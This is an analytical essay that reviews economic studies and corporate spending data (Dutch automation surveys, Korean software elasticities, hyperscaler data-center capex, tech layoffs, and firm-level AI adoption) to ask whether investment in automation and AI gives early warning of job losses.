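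People who stayed at a multinational earned 1.6 percent more after four years than they otherwise would have, while those who stayed at a domestic firm earned 1.4 percent less. Roesch could not explain the gap by industry, trade, contract type or the amount spent on automation.

Roesch also found that both kinds of firm hired about half as many new people after automating. An outsider without access to tax records could see a change of that size in job advertisements. The drop in hiring also affects people who appear in neither study's main results, because both studies follow workers who already had jobs at the firm.

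### The same burst of spending on computers

Statistics Netherlands runs a separate investment survey, which asks firms what they spent on computers and other hardware. Bessen and colleagues repeated the analysis with computer spending per worker for 25,107 firms that appeared in both surveys, using the same threshold of three times the usual level.

Firms spent about €2,500 per worker in the year of a spike in computer spending, compared with about €400 in the years before and after. The spike-year figure was more than double the average €1,125 per worker that the same group of firms spent on automation services. Yet long-serving workers lost no income after computer spikes and were no more likely to leave or to spend time out of work, with estimates close to zero and never statistically significant. Firms often had both computer and automation spikes within a few years, so Bessen and colleagues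 also looked at each kind on its own. The losses after automation spikes became slightly larger and the estimates for computers slightly smaller.

The difference probably comes from what the money is for. Replacing 500 old laptops can make up a large part of a company's spending in one year without changing who does what, and general office computers can help people do their existing work faster. A company that pays a specialist to automate its warehouse has usually picked out particular tasks for the system to take over.

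For early warning, the category of spending matters more than the total. Computer spending spiked at 52 percent of these firms and automation spending at only 28 percent, so many of the largest jumps in a combined total would have come from hardware purchases that did not reduce long-serving workers' pay. Roesch similarly found that, in the later period, spikes in spending on information and communications technology had less effect on departures than automation spikes did, and spikes in machinery spending raised departures only slightly.

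### How easily software replaces labor

The Dutch investment survey has recorded software only since 2012, so Bessen and colleagues could not test it separately. South Korean accounting rules require firms to list purchased software as an asset, separate from machinery. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used data on Korean firms and establishments to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and each type of capital.

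The method, which Aum and Shin (2022) describe in an earlier draft, compares regions of Korea. Wages vary between them, but machines and software cost about the same everywhere. Firms in high-wage regions therefore have a stronger reason to use capital instead of people. If they use much more software per worker than firms in low-wage regions, software must be a close substitute for labor.

The estimates were 1.6 for software and 0.6 for equipment, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 in the draft. The table shows what each figure implies for a 1 percent fall in the price of that kind of capital, with wages unchanged. It also includes a French estimate of substitution between hardware and software combined and all other inputs, including labor.

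| Type of capital | Elasticity | Change in amount used, relative to labor or other inputs | Change in spending on it, relative to labor or other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Korea | 1.6 | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| Equipment, Korea | 0.6 | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| Hardware and software, France | 0.39 | +0.39% | −0.61% |

Through substitution alone, cheaper software lowers labor's share of income in Korea, and cheaper machinery raises it. Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the fall in labor's share there between 1990 and 2018 to software.

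Half of that effect arose because firms that used software more intensively became more productive and raised their markups, the gap between their prices and their costs. Wages then make up a smaller part of a firm's income even if it keeps every worker. The other half came from software replacing workers directly.

The draft also compares individual firms over time, which comes closer to testing for early warning. Firms with more software relative to their value added in one year saw labor's share of income fall faster in the next. Their sales also grew faster. Machinery showed no clear link with labor's share. So the software on a firm's balance sheet predicted, about a year ahead, a change in how the firm divided its income.

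Software spending gave no early warning of job losses, because under the labor-demand rule an elasticity of 1.6 is consistent with either more jobs or fewer. Software that firms rent by subscription would also be missing from balance sheets, and most firms now buy AI this way.

Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, compared Korean regions by their exposure to AI, big data and cloud computing. Greater exposure was associated with fewer jobs for women, especially in services outside the IT industry, whereas earlier waves of computers and robots had mainly affected men in manufacturing. Because the study ranks regions by exposure, it does not show how long before the losses firms began spending.

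### Why the French results differ

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, a Banque de France working paper, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found information technology to be a poor substitute for other inputs. The elasticity of substitution was 0.39 across all industries and 0.48 in manufacturing. At those values, cheaper technology raises labor's share of income within a firm.

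In the French data, large firms use more hardware and software, relative to their labor and other capital, than small ones do. Lashkari and colleagues think this is because technology helps with problems that come with size, such as coordinating many plants. When technology gets cheaper, large firms' costs therefore fall the most, and they can cut prices and take sales from smaller competitors. Large French firms also pay a smaller share of their income to workers. Labor's share rose inside firms, but sales shifted toward firms where that share was low. The two effects roughly cancelled each other, so labor's share nationally hardly changed.

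The French and Korean results may conflict partly because the French figure combines hardware and software. Aum and Shin's low figure for equipment and the Dutch result for computers both suggest that hardware replaces few people. If hardware made up much of the French total, it could hide a higher elasticity for software.

A recent study of European countries, *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP* (Jerbashian, 2026), seems to point the other way. Jerbashian found that information technology and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together substitute for labor, while traditional capital complements it. But the study uses figures for whole countries. If cheaper technology moves sales to firms with a low labor share, a country can appear to replace labor with technology even when no single firm does so. Jerbashian's result could therefore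 be consistent with the French one. Such a shift in sales between firms cannot explain the Korean figure of 1.6, because Aum and Shin estimated it from individual firms and establishments.

Firm size might explain some of the rest. The French model allows technology use to increase as a firm grows, but the Korean model does not. If Korean firms in high-wage regions also tend to be larger, the Korean method would attribute to wages some software use that is due to size, and the estimate of 1.6 would be too high. The periods also differ, and the French data end in 2007, before much of the growth in rented and online software.

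Despite these disagreements, both studies found sales moving toward firms that use technology intensively and pay a low share of their income to workers. The published version of Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) keeps this finding. If jobs follow sales, some losses will be at firms that bought little technology, as happened with robots.

### Companies that write their own software

Software that a company develops for itself seems to be an early sign of growth more often than of job losses. In *Shocking Technology*, Bessen and Righi (2019) looked for large investments in custom software at 4,262 companies, most of them large and American, between 1990 and 2012. James Bessen also worked on the Dutch study. Companies rarely report what they spend on custom software, so Bessen and Righi used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of software developers on each company's staff. They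 counted an investment as large when that share grew by more than 30 percent in a year, for example from 1 percent to 1.35 percent. Such years made up 12 percent of the observations but 47 percent of the total increase in developers.

After a large investment, productivity rose by about 5 percent, revenue by 11 percent and employment of non-developers by 7 percent. Companies therefore employed about 4 percent fewer non-developers per dollar of revenue. Labor's share of revenue also fell, which fits the Korean finding, although Bessen and Righi had to estimate most companies' wage bills from industry averages.

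The Dutch results are compatible with this growth because Bessen and Righi measured company size, while the Dutch study followed existing employees. A company can grow by 7 percent while some of its long-serving staff leave and new people take different jobs. The spending also has a different purpose. Bessen and Righi give the example of eBay, which spent $89 million on developers and consultants in 2007 to improve its site and add products. Such work brings in customers, whereas a firm that hires a specialist to automate its invoices is more likely to be saving labor on business it already has.

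The companies may also have hired developers because they had spotted an opportunity that would have made them grow anyway. Their productivity, revenue and employment followed much the same path as other companies' before the investment, but that does not rule out an opportunity that appeared in the year they invested.

The average also hides big differences between industries. Manufacturers hired few extra people after these investments, or cut jobs, while companies in trade, finance and services hired many. Bessen and Righi think demand explains the difference. After decades of automation, factory goods are cheap enough that a further price cut may not bring many new customers. Spending on custom software might therefore be an early sign of job losses in mature industries but of hiring in younger ones.

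Large investments raised productivity by about as much after 2002 as before, but the later investments were followed by much less growth in revenue and employment. A forecast based on the 1990s would therefore have predicted too many jobs. Companies that employed AI or big data specialists had stronger employment growth after these investments, but fast-growing companies may have been more likely to hire such specialists. The data end in 2012, long before AI could answer customers' questions or write code.

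### Does anyone publish the figures in time?

Of these countries, the Netherlands comes closest to collecting a usable signal, because its survey separates automation services from computers and machinery. But the survey is annual, and researchers have used the data only after a long delay. Roesch's June 2024 paper ends with data for 2021.

Because the losses build over five years, a figure published late could still be useful. Suppose a Dutch firm has its spike in 2026 and the survey results come out at the end of 2027. By the yearly estimates in the 2020 draft, its long-serving workers would by then have lost 2.5 percent of a year's pay out of an eventual 10 percent, with three-quarters of the loss still to come. The results would be too late to warn of the quicker cuts that Roesch found at multinationals, where 10 of the 24 points came in the first year.

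The figure would also have to count spikes rather than add up spending, because bursts at different firms blur together in a national total. Its definition of a spike would have to use only data from past years. A table of the share of firms in each industry whose automation costs had tripled would be more informative than a national total, though it would not necessarily forecast job losses well.

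The United States has no equivalent. From 2003 to 2013, the Census Bureau surveyed firms about their spending on computers and software, including spending they did not record as an asset, but it did not separate out automation spending.

Korean balance sheets separate software from machinery, but they appear once a year and leave out subscriptions. The study of France used detailed investment records for 1995 to 2007 but analyzed hardware and software together.

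LinkedIn profiles show changes much sooner than any of these, because people update them when they change jobs, whereas company accounts come out later. But an increase in developers is the signal that most often came before hiring. This signal is also becoming harder to interpret, since AI coding tools let a company write more software without more developers.

The quickest official fix would be to collect the Dutch figure on automation spending every quarter. Dutch firms already record this spending separately in their books, and statistical agencies could publish a quarterly figure within the year of a spending spike, when the average long-serving worker has lost only about 1 percent of annual pay.

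## What does the data-center buildout say about future jobs?

The companies that build data centers report their capital spending within about a month of each quarter's end, far sooner than any survey of automation spending appears. Their servers run the AI that other firms rent to answer customers or write code, so a jump in server spending might come before a fall in demand for labor. Estimating job losses from that spending takes several more steps, most of which are hard to observe.

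### How much the largest spenders invest

In July 2026 the Financial Times put the year's planned data-center spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $725 billion, according to Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom* (2026). The third-quarter reports barely changed the total. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the latest plans and gets $720-740 billion.

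| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175-185 billion | $195-205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115-135 billion | $135-145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720-740 billion |

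Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Together, the four spent 84 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. Not all of this spending went into data centers. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

For comparison, American businesses together invested roughly $680 billion in software in 2024, if in-house software was a seventh of the total. The companies' figures don't translate directly into national ones, because they include sites abroad and BEA divides the spending between equipment and structures. Construction spending has reflected the boom too. In early December the Taiwanese news service Sunmedia reported that US construction spending had risen 1.7 percent in a month, more than expected, and attributed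 the rise to data centers.

None of the four companies has given a spending figure for 2027, but their executives used phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Analysts agree that spending will rise, but not on how much.

| Forecaster | Companies covered | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | 25% | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Hyperscalers and smaller AI clouds | about 40% | 7-9% |
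| Analyst consensus, October | Tech infrastructure | about 52% | – |
| TrendForce, October | Nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese | 60% | – |

The UBS forecast comes from Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the consensus forecast is for spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. TrendForce's total is higher, at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

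The most recent revisions are downward. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of capital spending by neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion through 2030. It also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft's data centers by 11 percent and for Amazon by 2 percent. Its analysts blamed high interest rates, weaker credit markets and trouble getting permits. Voters have made permits harder to get. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that J.P. Morgan counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, 40 of which went against development.

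Weak demand doesn't seem to be the reason for the smaller spending forecasts. Thoelcke (2026) notes in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that companies that rent out chips say customers are lined up for years. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### From servers to replaced workers

Data-center spending can eliminate jobs only if it buys computing capacity, the owner uses that capacity to provide services rather than train new models, customers buy those services, and some customers use them in place of workers.

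Capacity is fairly easy to follow, but dollars are a poor measure of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the four companies' capex. Rising prices can also make spending grow faster than capacity. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth from 50 to 60 percent, partly because of higher component prices. Ten percentage points of growth on spending of $957 billion is about $96 billion, and whatever part of that reflects higher prices buys no extra computing.

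Planned data-center capacity shows up in contracts before it shows up in capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex plan for the year. Some capacity may never appear in the capex of the company that uses it. For example, Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas and then lease them, with the leases starting in 2028 and 2029.

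How companies use their servers is much harder to see. Alphabet reports that 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35 percent to data centers, but it doesn't report how much of its computing went to training. The same servers can often train a model and then serve customers soon afterward. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, grew in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of the increase. The estimate doesn't measure how many agents the chips actually run.

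Sales come closer in time to any job losses than investment does, because customers generally pay for a service when they use it. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew 39 percent to $46 billion. The largest US companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year before on Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models. The number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, rose nearly 17-fold across all customers.

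These figures overlap. Amazon's newest AWS agreements include ones with Meta, OpenAI and Oracle, which also sell AI or computing. If a bank pays an AI company $100 and the AI company pays $60 of that to rent servers, the two suppliers report $160 of revenue although the bank spent only $100. Anyone adding up suppliers' revenue would first have to remove sales between suppliers.

Revenue also gives less warning than capex, because a customer may already have stopped hiring by the time a supplier records the payment. It still gives much earlier warning than the occupational survey. It would be a useful signal if suppliers reported what their customers did with the service, but they don't. A bank that replaces clerks and a game studio that generates dialogue for its characters can buy the same tokens at the same price, but only the bank needs fewer people for work it already did.

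### What $725 billion would have to earn

A rough calculation shows how many jobs the spending could replace. Suppose everything the four companies planned to buy in 2026 lasts five years, so that it costs $145 billion a year. The companies also have to pay for power and staff and make a profit, so suppose sales have to be double that. If every dollar of sales came from wages that customers saved, and a worker costs $100,000 a year, the sales would replace 2.9 million workers:

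$$\frac{\$725\text{ billion}}{5}\times 2=\$290\text{ billion a year},\qquad \frac{\$290\text{ billion}}{\$100{,}000}=2.9\text{ million}$$

The estimate from the updated plans is nearly the same, at 2.9 to 3.0 million. That is a little under 2 percent of US payroll jobs, though many of the companies' customers are abroad. If the companies keep investing at this rate or faster, each year's purchases add to the total.

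The answer depends heavily on how long the assets last. Alphabet says its servers generally last six years and its data centers seven to 40. If 65 percent of the $725 billion lasts six years and the rest lasts 20, the annual cost is about $91 billion instead of $145 billion, and the number of workers falls to 1.8 million.

Job losses could exceed 2.9 million, because that estimate assumes that customers pay a dollar for AI to save a dollar of wages, which would give them no reason to buy. At the hypothetical support desk, 50 cents of computing saved ten minutes of a person's time, worth $5. If every customer saved at that rate, $290 billion of sales would replace $2.9 trillion of wages, or 29 million workers. Few tasks are likely to save that much, but the number of jobs replaced per dollar of AI revenue varies with the savings.

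The money to pay for data centers also doesn't have to come from wages. Someone who pays for a chatbot to plan holidays probably wasn't employing a travel agent. A shoe shop that pays Meta for better-aimed advertisements uses its marketing budget. A drug company may pay for millions of simulations it would never have hired people to do. If nobody rents the servers, investors bear the loss, and the jobs that disappear are at the builders and suppliers, as they were after the technology boom of the late 1990s.

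According to the companies' own figures, Meta, which makes its money mainly from advertising, plans to spend about $140 billion. Amazon spent about 35 percent of its third-quarter capital spending outside AWS, its cloud business, which would come to $77 billion over the year. Together that is about 30 percent of the four companies' spending. If half the sales from the remaining 70 percent replaced wages dollar for dollar, they would replace about 1 million workers, perhaps half of them in other countries. The share of sales that replaces wages is a guess, and the estimate leaves out Amazon's spending on robots, which can replace warehouse workers directly.

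The recent downgrades show another problem with using the calculation as a forecast. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds by about $515 billion, largely because of interest rates, credit and permits. By the same arithmetic, 2.1 million fewer jobs would be lost, even though the work AI is able to do did not change. Less capacity may still slow automation, because customers are already waiting and suppliers will have less to sell or will charge more for it.

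### Jobs that the buildout creates

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. A hypothetical $10 billion site that divides its costs as Alphabet does would spend $3.5 billion on the building, power and cooling and $6.5 billion on servers and networking. If a quarter of the $3.5 billion went to construction workers at $100,000 each per year, the project would provide 8,750 years of work, or about 2,900 jobs for three years. Once open, the site might need 150 permanent staff.

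By the arithmetic above, the site also has to earn $4 billion a year. That would replace 40,000 workers if all of it came from wages, or 14,000 if 35 percent did. The construction jobs come first and are all near the site, where county payroll data could easily show them, while the lost jobs come later and could be anywhere.

A rise in data-center investment first increases hiring. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the bank's view that data-center jobs are offsetting some of the losses from weaker hiring elsewhere. While construction continues, anyone looking only at total employment would therefore underestimate how many jobs AI is removing.

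Goldman Sachs expects the boost that AI investment gives to economic growth to peak by early 2027. That boost depends on how much spending increases each year, so it can shrink while spending is still rising. Construction jobs could last beyond the peak because they depend on the total amount companies spend. If spending rises by 8 percent in 2028 instead of 40, builders may still need slightly more people than the year before. They would start cutting jobs if spending fell, but those layoffs would be weak evidence that AI was replacing anyone.

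Spending on servers supports fewer American jobs than spending on buildings, because much of the money goes to chips made abroad. Servers also wear out or become obsolete sooner, so a company has to keep buying them even after it stops expanding.

### Layoffs at the companies that spend most

The companies that spend the most on data centers have also cut many of their own staff. *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarizes the Financial Times analysis, reports that American tech companies had cut close to 140,000 jobs by late July 2026. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of those cuts, about 6 percent of their combined corporate workforce. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) counts 196,000 tech workers affected during the year by late October, though the two counts may not cover the same companies.

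Anyone who had taken the January capital spending plans as a warning of layoffs at these four companies would have been right within months. But the companies are mostly sellers of AI computing, and their servers are largely for other people's work. Only one of the four possible explanations for the cuts is that AI is doing the jobs.

The companies need cash, and they may be cutting staff to help pay for data centers. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft combined. Oracle is under even more pressure. In the three months to August, it had capital spending of $28.5 billion and revenue of $19.3 billion, and it raised $19.9 billion by selling new shares, according to SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026).

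Layoffs can pay for only a small part of this spending, however. If each of the 50,000 workers cost $300,000 a year, the four companies that cut them save $15 billion a year. That is a little over 2 percent of their capex for the year, which is about $640 billion with Oracle's latest quarter annualized.

The savings from job cuts look larger next to profits than next to spending, because a company spreads the cost of its servers over several years. Amazon plans to spend $92 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. Spread over five years, that increase would reduce annual profit by about $18 billion. Cutting 30,000 people at $300,000 each would save $9 billion a year, half of that amount. A manager who wants to protect reported profit therefore has a reason to cut staff, even though the cuts could not pay for the data centers.

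Alphabet offers a small test of the cash explanation. It was not among the four companies the Financial Times singled out in July, although it spends more than Meta or Microsoft. On 28 October it reported negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion for the quarter, and by 5 November McIntyre (2026) had reported in *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* that buyouts had spread to Google. The timing fits, but this is one company, and managers would have planned the buyouts before the results came out.

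The need for cash to build data centers cannot explain every layoff. Mullick's *Major layoffs of 2026* (2026) lists 20 large cuts through August, including cuts at Etsy, an online marketplace that has no hyperscale data centers to pay for.

Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, thinks many tech executives hired too many people after the pandemic and would rather talk about AI than admit it. Outsiders can check this against Meta's headcount. Meta had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019, 86,500 at the end of 2022 and 67,300 at the end of 2023, according to its annual results, so it had already reversed nearly half of its pandemic hiring before the current boom. It then started hiring again, and Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, up 6 percent from a year earlier.

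In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs. Its reported headcount of 75,472 at the end of June still included most of those people (Meta, 2026). Without them, Meta would have about 67,500 employees, almost the same number as at the end of 2023. The cuts therefore undid the hiring of 2024 and 2025. Meta may have hired too many people in those years as well, but the hiring spree of 2020-2022 explains the 2026 cuts only if Meta cut too few jobs in 2023.

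AI may also be doing some of the work. In its filing, Oracle says its restructuring plan, which it expects to cost about $2.8 billion, includes "the adoption and integration of artificial intelligence technologies across certain functions". The company's revenue rose 30 percent in a year, and Meta's rose 26 percent. Automation would produce growing sales with fewer employees. But renting out servers brings in much more revenue per employee than selling software and support, so Oracle's revenue per employee would rise as its data centers filled up even if AI did none of its employees' work. Companies that sell AI also have a commercial reason to say it can replace their own staff.

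Companies can also cut jobs when their priorities change. Meta is moving money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, to AI. If an engineer loses a job designing headsets as a result, the cause is the shift in spending toward AI, not AI doing the engineer's work.

The cash and priority explanations for the cuts have the best support at the big spenders, where the evidence for automation is mostly the companies' own statements. Headcount by occupation would help distinguish these explanations. If AI took over the work, the cuts should be concentrated in jobs such as customer support and programming, and those jobs should stay unfilled while the workload grows. If the companies were short of cash, the cuts should also reach teams whose work AI can't do, and hiring should pick up when cash flow recovers.

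## Do firms that spend more on AI go on to employ fewer people?

Company accounts rarely record rented AI as investment, so researchers have usually had to infer which firms used it. Card and bank records now show some firms' AI payments directly, and the firms that spent the most per employee went on to hire more people than similar firms. Studies that identify AI users from job ads, staff surveys or executives' remarks found slower hiring or no change.

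### AI spending in card and bank records

Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, has records of when each customer first paid an AI supplier and how much. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Kharazian, Simon and Stevens linked those payments to monthly headcounts for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. Revelio Labs compiles the headcounts from online professional profiles.

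A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. Kharazian and colleagues divided its spending in those three months by its headcount just before adoption, and classed the top third of adopters as heavy spenders. They then compared each adopter with firms that adopted later, as in the Dutch study of automation spending, but only within the same spending group. Before adopting, heavy spenders typically grew by 8.9 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never bought AI.

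| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount, average over two years | −0.6% (could be zero) | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | −1.7% (could be zero) | +12.0% |

The gap at heavy spenders widened from about 7 percent after six months to 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two years. The two-year figure is imprecise because few firms had been adopters that long.

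These gains are probably too large for the AI spending to have caused them. A heavy spender with 27 employees initially paid about $900 a month for AI, or $11,000 a year. Growing 57 percent would add 15 people, whose salaries would total about $1.9 million a year at the group's average pay. More likely, a young company raises money or wins customers, then hires people and buys AI tools for them. About a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted.

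Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't remove this problem if firms buy AI just as they start to expand. There is some sign that they do, because heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before adoption. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 such months. The gains were also statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies. In finance the estimate was slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out a large loss or a large gain.

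The light spenders deserve more attention than the headline result gives them because they were much bigger firms and employed about 95 percent of workers at firms that adopted AI. Their headcount didn't change, but the share of entry-level staff fell by half a percentage point. Kharazian's explanation, in HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, is that many of these firms have a few chatbot subscriptions they haven't built into their work.

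A jump in a small software company's AI spending in 2024 was a reasonable sign that it would hire, whatever caused the hiring. That sign would have worked only while fast-growing companies were the heavy buyers. If a bank's AI spending jumps in 2027 because it is automating its back office, its employment could fall afterwards.

### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

Firms can also cut paid work without changing their headcount, by hiring fewer freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to follow firms that paid for freelancers on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The study counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending, because payments to Google or Microsoft for AI are hard to separate from payments for their other products.

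The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. If AI replaces freelancers, the firms that relied on them most should cut that spending most and buy more AI. Compared with the least reliant group, the most reliant group's share of spending on AI rose by 0.8 percentage points and its share on freelancers fell by 15 points. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The estimate for the next most reliant group was 30 cents, but it was significant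 only in the last quarter.

Those rates would be the price of replacing a freelancer only if AI did all the work the freelancers had done. A firm that cuts $10,000 of freelance writing and spends $300 on AI might have stopped publishing its newsletter, or hired a writer. The comparison also selects firms that spent heavily on freelancers in the spring of 2022, and some may have had one-off projects, so their spending would have fallen anyway. The firms most reliant on freelancers had spent significantly more on them in late 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The later drop was much larger and lasted, which suggests AI explains some of it.

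Even if the result is correct, replacing freelancers explains little of the firms' AI spending. Freelance spending fell by 0.52 percent of the firms' budgets. If firms spent 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, that accounts for 0.016 of the 2.85 points that went to AI, or less than 1 percent. At 30 cents, it accounts for about 5 percent. Nearly all the money went to AI for other purposes, so a firm's total AI spending would not have shown how many freelancers it had dropped. The payroll survey would not have shown the loss either, because it leaves out self-employed people.

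### Firms that advertise for AI staff

Firms that build AI into their work often have to hire people to do it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched 199 million US job ads for these positions, first by keyword and then with a language model to discard ads that only mentioned AI. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such position by March 2025. Of about 281,000 firms, 10,433 (under 4 percent) were adopters, and they accounted for about 16 percent of employment.

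Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same path as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall behind in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The fall among juniors was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The decline in junior jobs came from weaker hiring. Each quarter, adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers than the comparison implied, and 1.1 fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80 percent cut in hiring, but they divide by the average for all firms, which was 5 junior hires a quarter. Adopters were much bigger and hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter over the whole period, so the cut was probably closer to 25 percent. The net loss of 2.9 junior jobs a quarter adds up to 26 over the nine quarters to March 2025. Adopters had about 226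 junior employees on average, so they lost about 12 percent, which is reasonably close to the main estimate.

The ads might have given an outsider who tracked them about six months' warning. In a second comparison, Hosseini and Lichtinger lined firms up by the date of their first AI ad. Junior employment showed no unusual change in the two years before the ad, started to fall about six months after it, and was 8 percent lower after two years.

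But in the first comparison the decline started in early 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 firms had posted such an ad. The two results are consistent only if the earliest adopters did most of the cutting at first. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped hiring juniors before adopting AI because they expected it to do the work soon, but they don't test this directly. If managers expected too much of AI, hiring could recover.

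Something other than AI may also have affected these firms in 2023. More than half were in information or professional services, and technology companies had hired heavily after the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for separate trends in each industry and found that adopters had not shrunk more than other firms after earlier interest-rate increases. That makes the rate increases of 2022-23 a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out another cause specific to these firms. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* that the gap between junior and senior job postings in exposed occupations opened in 2021-22, before ChatGPT's release.

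### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024 about AI, and linked their answers to tax records of their hours and pay. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including customer support, accounting and software development. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots.

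Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as it did in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at the others. Total hours differed by no more than 2 percent, and the share of early-career workers by no more than a third of a percentage point. Hiring and departures didn't differ, even where the employer also supplied its own chatbot and trained people to use it.

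Those limits put a rough ceiling on AI's part in the Danish decline. If every workplace that encouraged AI use had suffered the largest loss consistent with the data, the early-career share would have fallen by $0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$ points across all workplaces. It actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent. Adoption could therefore explain at most a quarter of the decline, and the central estimate is that it explains almost none.

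This comparison would miss cuts at firms that reduced hiring because they expected AI to improve but had not yet encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such cuts would pull their estimates toward zero. The two groups were also less different than they sound, because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

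Hours held steady partly because 85 percent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking the chatbots' output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. These new tasks are the reinstatement effect inside existing jobs, and they would not appear in any count of new positions.

### Companies that discuss AI with investors

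Listed companies talk to investors every quarter, and the transcripts are public within days. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to read the transcripts of 13,331 companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described actually using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had similar size, growth and profitability but never met this test.

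After companies adopted AI, their employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than at the paired companies. The difference was 0.3 points before ChatGPT and 0.7 points since, and the earlier difference could easily be zero. The increase between the two periods is smaller than its margin of error, so the estimates are too imprecise to support Rice and Guerrini's view that AI has begun to replace workers.

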